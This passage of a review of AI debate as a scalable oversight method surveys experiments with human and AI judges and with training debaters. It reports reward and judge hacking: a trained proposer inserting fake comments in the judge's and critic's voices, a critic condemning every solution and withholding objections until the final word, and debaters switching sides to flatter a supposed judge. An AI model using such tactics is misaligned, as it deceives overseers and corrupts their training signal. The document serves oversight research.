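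Six AI models judged each manipulated debate before any person saw it. Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. This selection probably made the effect larger. But training against an AI judge also favours arguments that sway AI models, so selected debates may be the more relevant test. The experiment doesn't show whether debaters would learn these techniques by themselves, because the researchers told them which to use.

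Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the order was the same in every version of a story, so the two stories in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier. Overall accuracy was close to 50%, perhaps because detective stories are written to mislead and the innocent suspect in each debate was the one readers found most suspicious.

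After giving their verdicts, 88 people correctly identified which side had used a manipulative style. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising manipulation may help people resist it, but they may also be quicker to see it in an argument they have already rejected.

Another possible defence is to direct judges to physical evidence. Judges whose explanations focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists for this purpose. However, the difference in accuracy could also arise because some stories contained clearer physical evidence than others.

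### Why both results can be true

Carro and colleagues found that debate makes people more accurate, and Liu and colleagues found that style can sway their verdicts. These results are compatible because Carro and colleagues measured the change in average accuracy when neither side had special instructions about style, while Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on versions of the same debate that differed only in one side's style.

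Suppose the true side wins 58% of debates when both debaters write in an ordinary style, and a manipulative style adds 0.35 to the log-odds of whoever uses it. The logistic model of the truth advantage then gives these results:

| Who uses the manipulative style | True side wins |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 58% |
| Only the honest side | 66% |
| Only the dishonest side | 49% |
| Both sides | 58% |

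If the honest and dishonest sides are equally likely to use the style, the true side still wins about 58% of debates on average. An experiment that measures only average accuracy would therefore not detect the effect of style. The 58% and the 0.35 come from different questions and different judges, so the table only illustrates how the true side's modest advantage can disappear when a dishonest debater finds an effective technique before its opponent does.

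## Debate experiments with AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than human ones, so researchers can run thousands of debates and change one rule at a time. In most of these experiments, the debaters follow a prompt and have had no training in debate.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The 2018 proposal for AI debate included an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. Neither could lie about a pixel, but each could choose the pixels that suited its case. The debaters were search programs that picked each move by simulating thousands of possible continuations, so they could play well without training.

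| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins if the liar can change its claim | Honest side wins if the liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar could change its claim, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The judge therefore chose among all ten digits, as it did with random pixels, so the rise from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels is the fairest measure of what debate added. Making the liar commit to one digit in advance raised accuracy by almost as much again. Cross-examination is meant to have the same effect in verbal debates.

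The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. A debater defending a 5 couldn't show the judge the empty space where an 8 would have a stroke.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested debates between language models on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each and about five million calls to the models. In three tasks the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth used questions with images, which the judge could also see. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for three rounds, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

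Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on all the tasks. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, article hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden (text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

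Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and so had little to gain from them. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges. GPT-3.5's improvement when nothing was hidden from it is only weak evidence (p = 0.037), because the researchers made many such comparisons. When there was an article, every judge did best by reading it directly. Debate helped pass on hidden information but did little to make up for weaker reasoning.

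Most changes to the rules made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three. When debaters wrote four versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one, they won more often, but the judge did not become significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues see this as a mildly bad sign for training, because choosing the most persuasive version roughly imitates training a debater to win.

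Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either lowered their accuracy or had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may then rely on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

Encouragingly, all the debaters had a higher Elo rating when they argued for correct answers. This truth advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, whereas it did in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The measured advantage may also be too large, because developers had trained these models to be honest, which could make them worse at defending falsehoods.

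### Why judge accuracy can mislead

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that when debate beats consultancy with assigned answers, the result mostly shows that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time.

In open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to argue for, a judge could score well just by trusting the AI, which is a problem for the experiment. In a small test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

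Kenton and colleagues looked separately at the debates and consultancies in which a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. Overall, the judge was no more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, and was sometimes less accurate.

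Debate can be better for training without making the judge more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a model chooses the right answer 84% of the time. After a consultancy, the judge accepts 95% of the model's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, and is 81% accurate. After a debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and is 79% accurate. Yet being right raises the model's chance of acceptance by 35 percentage points in the debate, compared with only 5 in the consultancy.

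Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring this incentive directly, with what they call the agent score difference:

ASD = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who believes whatever the model argues assigns both answers a probability of 1, so the score is zero.

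When both sides of a debate speak at the same time and are equally skilled, the judge sees the same arguments whichever side is being scored, so the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to one. If the judge gives the true answer 80%, the false answer gets 20% and the score is 1.39.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The results use a version of the score based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2. A score of zero means that truth and falsehood are rewarded equally.

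| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but its lead over a judge working alone was small, and the sample was small too. The poor result for consultancy is more striking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. However, the consultants were also given different instructions from the debaters and were told that their arguments did not have to be correct, which could explain some of the difference.

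The measure has its own weakness, since it relies on today's models to imitate a dishonest system realistically when prompted to argue for a wrong answer.

### Oversight as the skill gap grows

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one as the gap between their Elo ratings grows. They were interested in nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. They used four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. At the same Elo gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate.

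Success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system got stronger. The ranking also partly reflects differences between the games, since choosing between two arguments may be easier than finding a flaw that someone has hidden in a program.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate helps when the judge can see both the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with it. Both then gave two speeches, and a weaker model from the same developer decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared debate with open consultancy.

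The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The F1 score for wrong answers is high only if the judge rejects most of the wrong answers and most of the answers it rejects are wrong.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in judge's score from consultancy to debate (points) |
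|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7* |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

*\*Statistically significant change.*

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than in consultancy, without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones. For example, a critic could point to an input on which a program failed, and the judge could then try it.

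Debate's gain over consultancy in the larger Qwen pairing depends partly on the judge's prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain fell to 7.3 points.

Using more computing power doesn't fully explain the gains. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. This didn't significantly change the larger Qwen judge's performance, and it worsened the smaller one's.

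### What separated the successes from the failures

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings. One was the critic-judge gap, which is how much better the critic is at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The gap was positive where debate helped. It was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pairing and less than one point for the smaller Qwen pairing, so those critics had almost nothing to add.

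All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems and scored 76% to 91% at checking. This difference couldn't be used to predict where debate would help, because a critic can be much better at checking than at solving and still be no better at checking than the judge.

The judges also differed in whether they checked the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, and recorded whether it had worked anything out for itself. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 88% of the full consultancies and debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to summarise what each side had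 said without checking it.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. With only five pairings, other differences in ability could also explain the pattern.

Another test supports the view that the critic-judge gap matters. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, the 122B model that had written them. The stronger judge scored 0.81 after consultancy, compared with 0.69 for the original judge, but both scored about 0.84 after debate. Debate added only 3.3 points for the stronger judge, compared with 14.0 for the original, because the stronger judge could find most of the errors without a critic.

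Where debate helped, the judges scored within three points of the critics. A judge could do this by checking the critic's claims well or by copying its verdict. Later results from the team suggest that copying was part of the reason. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap may arise because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But if a judge mostly copies the critic, debate is no more reliable than the critic.

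The team added mathematics problems. Debate significantly beat consultancy for the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairings, but the gpt-oss judge did no better after a debate (0.746) than when it saw only the solution (0.750). Debate beat consultancy for that judge only because the proposer's one-sided defence had made its judgments worse.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

In the three successful pairings, removing every speech after the critic's opening had no measurable effect. The judge gave the same verdict with and without those speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Further argument adds little once the critic has named an input that breaks a program, because the judge can work through the program with that input. More speeches also don't help if the judge doesn't check the claim.

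Kenton et al. and Pallavi Sudhir et al. also found no benefit from extra turns. The theory of debate predicts a benefit only for problems that debaters have to narrow down over several steps, and Pallavi Sudhir et al. suggest their mathematics problems may have been too simple. The models had also never learned to use a rebuttal well. For labelling answers of this kind, a solution and one independent critique seem to be enough, and they use less compute than a full debate.

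### Whether this counts as debate

Another debate researcher objected that the critic in this experiment may agree with the proposer, so the set-up looks more like a grader with extra help than a contest. The team accepted that the format is collaborative. They chose it to allow a fair comparison with open consultancy, in which nobody has to defend a falsehood, and they plan to train models in both collaborative and zero-sum versions.

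This reply justifies the comparison but leaves a large gap. A critic that tries to be right can help a judge who copies it, but one rewarded only for getting solutions rejected would mislead that judge.

The researcher also objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject solutions in more equal numbers. Suppose half the solutions are right and two judges decide at random. The judge who accepts 50% of the solutions has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while the judge who accepts 90% scores about 0.40. Since consultancy makes judges more likely to accept, the measure could make debate look better than it is.

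The team answered by calculating how much of the gain this effect could explain. In the larger Qwen pairing, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would differ by only 0.01, compared with the observed gain of 0.14. The team also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, which is 50% for any random judge. Debate raised it by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. The gains in ordinary accuracy were smaller, at 8 to 11 points, but still significant, so the choice of measure affects the size of the gains but does not account for them.

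### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater with a wrong answer may sincerely believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They used moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. Each of four models answered every question five times and then again in different words. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all the models were consistent and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

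All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whichever debater argued for it, which suggests that its own views strongly influenced its decisions. Since AI models often have similar views, debaters may have done better when arguing for their beliefs because the judge already shared them, not because sincere arguments are better.

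A second comparison fits this explanation. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for its own view and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence. If sincerity made arguments better, one would expect the opposite.

When the models could choose a side, they often gave up their own view for the one the judge supposedly held. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone who would disagree with the model. Models rarely switched sides without this description, which was false because the actual judge had instructions to be objective. A debater that is told what the judge believes may therefore argue for that view even when it is free to defend its own answer.

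### The advantage of replying last

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judge favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns. Each of the six pairs of models had 290 such debates, and in five of the pairs the second speaker won significantly more than half. If order made no difference, the second speaker would usually win between about 128 and 162 of the 290.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates where the speakers take turns and debates where they speak simultaneously. This is compatible with an advantage for the second speaker. If the second speaker gains the same advantage whether right or wrong, and is right half the time, the judge's average accuracy may hardly change even though speaking order affects individual verdicts.

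### When checking a few facts makes the judge worse

In a 2026 test, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional continents. The debaters had a page-long description of each continent. The judge did not, but it could ask another model a limited number of times whether the description supported a claim. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest side wins, Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Dishonest side wins, Llama 3 8B as judge |
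|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Both judges did worse with a few questions. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that result comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other results.

The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from the fact-checker's wrong answers. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made an honest debater look like a liar. A better fact-checker would prevent this kind of mistake.

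The smaller judge had a different problem. It often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side, and then trusted that side's conclusion. More accurate checks would not have helped, since the results were already correct. A judge with few checks has to use them on the claims that decide the question. Otherwise, a debater can mislead it by including true claims that don't matter.

### AI judges and legal argument

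A good judge should respond to arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied whether AI judges do this, using 15 court cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, so experts had disagreed about the answer. AI models of different abilities wrote arguments for both sides, and other AI models read the facts and arguments and decided who should win.

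The study measures how much the verdict depends on who wrote the arguments. It cannot measure accuracy or whether arguing for the truth gives an advantage, because the cases had no agreed right answer. beSpacific's *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* quotes the figures from the shorter first version of the study. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% of cases before the least persuadable judge and in more than 90% before the most persuadable. Larger judge models tended to be somewhat less persuadable, according to the Scottish Legal News article *Study*.

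In Elo terms, a 63% win rate is a lead of 92 points and a 90% win rate is a lead of 382. Suppose the truth wins 60% of debates between equals, an advantage of about 70 points. If the strongest advocate then argued for a falsehood against the weakest, the true side would win about 47% of the time before the least persuadable judge, where the skill gap is 92 points, and 14% before the most persuadable, where it is 382. These estimates are probably too low for questions with a clear answer, where a skilled advocate has less room to sway the judge. Still, AI judges can differ greatly in how much an advocate's skill sways them.

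### When a panel of AI judges helps

A majority vote corrects many mistakes if the judges make them independently, but none if the judges always make the same ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where AI judges fall between these extremes. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Averaging k equally variable errors with this correlation leaves a variance of (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of a single judge. Averaging n independent errors leaves 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

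n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

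The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Giving the more accurate judges more weight, or combining the votes in other standard ways, closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
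|---|---|---|---|
| Implication between sentences, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| Implication between sentences, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

The panel did beat its average member by about 4.5 points on the first set, so it is useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, and the best judge on those may not be the best on others.

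These were not debates, and people often disagreed about the answers. Some of the shared errors may have arisen because the models consistently read the instructions differently from people. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the models chose the better of two AI responses, which is closer to judging a debate. In the 2026 debate experiments, panels of seven AI judges also showed no reliable benefit over panels of three.

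Asking one model several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model on one test. At 0.95, five verdicts are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent voting would predict, so using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

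Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate each other before deciding. When they paired the smallest Qwen3 model with a much stronger one, accuracy rose by about 30 points from the first round to the last. But their program counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for option A and didn't record how often this happened, so some of the rise may come from judges giving readable answers in later rounds. Some may also come from the weak judge adopting the strong one's verdict.

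A developer can estimate φ from a sample of debates with known answers before paying for more judges. If φ is 0.1, nine judges are worth five independent votes. If φ is 0.4, three judges are worth 1.7 votes and nine are worth only 2.1, so the last six add very little.

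## Training AI systems to win debates

Training debaters is a harder test of debate than prompting them, because training reinforces any argument that wins verdicts, including arguments that untrained models almost never produce. Suppose 1% of a critic's objections use a trick that persuades the judge whether or not the solution is right. Before training, the trick barely affects the judge's accuracy, but if each training step raises the odds of using it by 10%, the critic will use it in about half of its objections after 48 steps and in 99% after 100.

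### One training step

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study at Google DeepMind, one model plays both sides of a debate between a proposer, Alice, and a critic, Bob. As Alice, it receives a maths problem, reasons in private and writes a solution. As Bob, it reads the solution and writes a critique. A judge model, which doesn't change during training, reads the solution and critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's and Bob's rewards add up to one.

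The training algorithm has to compare alternatives to learn from these rewards. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn at random, keep everything before it fixed, and sample several versions of that turn. Suppose the turn is Bob's, and four critiques of the same solution earn him 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. A common method subtracts the average, 0.5, from each reward, then makes the last critique more likely and the first less likely. When the turn is Alice's, the algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem, and in neither case does it use the correct answer.

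Kenton and colleagues don't mind if Bob lies, because users will receive only Alice's solution. They compare him to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

### The first positive result

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan reported that training debaters at Anthropic had not made the judge significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) published the first positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and argued for assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge could not see.

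The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between GPT-4 models. They then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo with extra training on human verdicts. Without that training, it agreed 72% of the time with a consultant that argued for one answer without an opponent, although the consultant's answer was right only half the time.

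The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also persuaded the judge more often, 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Debaters that did better with the trained judge also did better with a different judge, GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

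| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The opposing consultants never saw each other's speeches, so most of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant came from judges hearing a case for each answer. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after longer ones. Arnesen and colleagues showed that training can make debates more informative, but because they assigned each debater an answer, they couldn't test whether training teaches models to choose better answers.

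### Better answers and a worse judge

A 2026 experiment let the proposer choose its own answer. Two copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, debated competition maths problems. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of Qwen. In the short version, the judge read a solution and a critique. The long version also let the proposer reply and then gave the critic another turn. For comparison, the researchers also trained the proposer alone, using the judge's verdicts in some runs and the correct answers in others.

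With the Llama judge, both versions of debate improved the proposer's answers more than training on the judge's verdicts alone, but less than training on the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the runs differed little, probably because this judge could already classify nearly every solution correctly.

The judges became less accurate as the answers improved. In the long debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, calling it, for example, incomplete or insufficient as a proof. In the long debates, it would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

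Answers can improve even as the judge becomes less accurate, because the proposer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30% and 10%. If 80% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right solution is still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, down from 50. The proposer keeps learning from this weaker signal, and would stop only if the difference reached zero.

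The rules encouraged this behaviour. The critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right. The critic also always had the last word, so nobody could expose its final objection as false.

The researchers suggest having both sides give their final statements simultaneously, or heavily penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. With simultaneous statements alone, the critic would still get no reward for admitting that a solution is right. The penalty would change that incentive, but someone has to decide which objections are spurious, and the judge was unable to do that.

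These results are preliminary. They come from a single random seed, and the researchers spent more time improving the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They also didn't test an untrained critic, so it isn't clear how much the critic's training contributed to the better answers.

### Imitating training with repeated sampling

Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, tested this in 2026 without training any models. It roughly imitated training with best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of a model's N answers the judge rates highest. Researchers can apply this method to the proposer and the critic separately.

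For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each solution was right after reading the debate about it. With this pool of texts, the researchers could calculate what any amount of selection would produce. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) by the judge's score, drawing n of them with replacement and keeping the best selects the one ranked r with probability

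(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. The critic's ranking is reversed, so the critique that lowers the judge's score most comes first.

Suppose the judge gives an incorrect program a score of 0.9 and a correct one 0.8, and the program with the higher score is selected. The incorrect program wins. If critiques lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, the correct program wins instead.

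The main tests used 28 hard questions drawn from programming problems (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs in Lean (miniF2F). Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Adding a critic removed this over-fitting to the judge, and also helped on the formal proofs. On the grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

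Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Debate involves more text than a solution alone, so the researchers also tried giving the proposer an equal amount of extra thinking. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference to accuracy. A follow-up analysis suggests that sampling many critiques helps mainly because their effects average out, and that choosing the most damaging ones adds little, except perhaps on programming problems with a rebuttal. Results also varied by question. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they worked out an input on which the program failed. On one problem, even the strongest critic couldn't do this, and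 selecting critiques made accuracy worse.

A critic can correctly convince a judge that a program is wrong while relying on a false calculation. In one example, the problem asked how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree, and the program used an incorrect formula. In a weak critique, the critic tried a few small cases, found no error and left the judge 59% confident in the program. In a stronger one, the critic claimed that for a centre with two neighbours the formula gives 6 but the right answer is 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The right answer is actually 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the second.

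Training a critic could still be useful despite the null result. The questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger. Best-of-N also picks only from what a model already writes, one question at a time, whereas a model being trained can learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others.

### The Google DeepMind study

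Kenton and colleagues trained a debater of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The debater's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers to measure progress and to train one comparison run, which gave an approximate upper limit on performance.

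| What the reward came from | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.63% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

Training on the judge's verdicts alone peaked at 72.63, compared with 74.74 for debate and 77.30 for training on correct answers. Debate's 2.11-point gain closed 45% of the 4.67-point gap between the other two methods.

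This percentage is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. If the ceiling were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak really is higher than the baseline's. They note that this figure is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

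Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. A developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its best is more useful than the two-point gain suggests. However, the researchers had reduced the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice, so slower learning could explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

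To see whether the model was still improving, Kenton and colleagues also had versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training debate each other. Alice improved for roughly the first 40% of training and Bob for the first 25%. After that, neither clearly improved, and they didn't keep relearning old strategies.

### What the models learned to write

Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions in the voices of the judge and of Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

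In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile and that letter 9 would always come first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. She then wrote that Bob "can't find flaws" and that the judge would follow her logic. The judge accepted her answer.

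But letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, not one. The total over all 128 combinations is 704.

Alice didn't use these tricks when she faced a critic, though she still took shortcuts. Bob often pointed out real gaps. In one debate, Alice's solution required an equation to have three positive roots, and Bob showed that with her answer it had only one. He also complained about harmless ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones. Early in training he often admitted that a solution was right, but his reward made this rare later on, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions.

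The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she did so at first but learned to solve the problems properly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, because a model can learn to ignore a prompt more easily than it can unlearn a goal from earlier training.

The team also trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. In either case, a critic that can identify the correct answer may learn what sways the judge more easily than how to explain the truth to it.

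Tricks of this kind may also transfer easily to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was smaller when rewards came from a judge than when they were based on correct answers. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which evolves debate strategies over 20 generations of tournaments, presents such transfer as an advantage, since a model rewarded only for correct answers may memorise them. Kenton and colleagues offer a less welcome explanation for their result. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, so learning to exploit them helps more widely than learning a piece of mathematics that may apply to only a few.

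### Weaker judges and extra rounds

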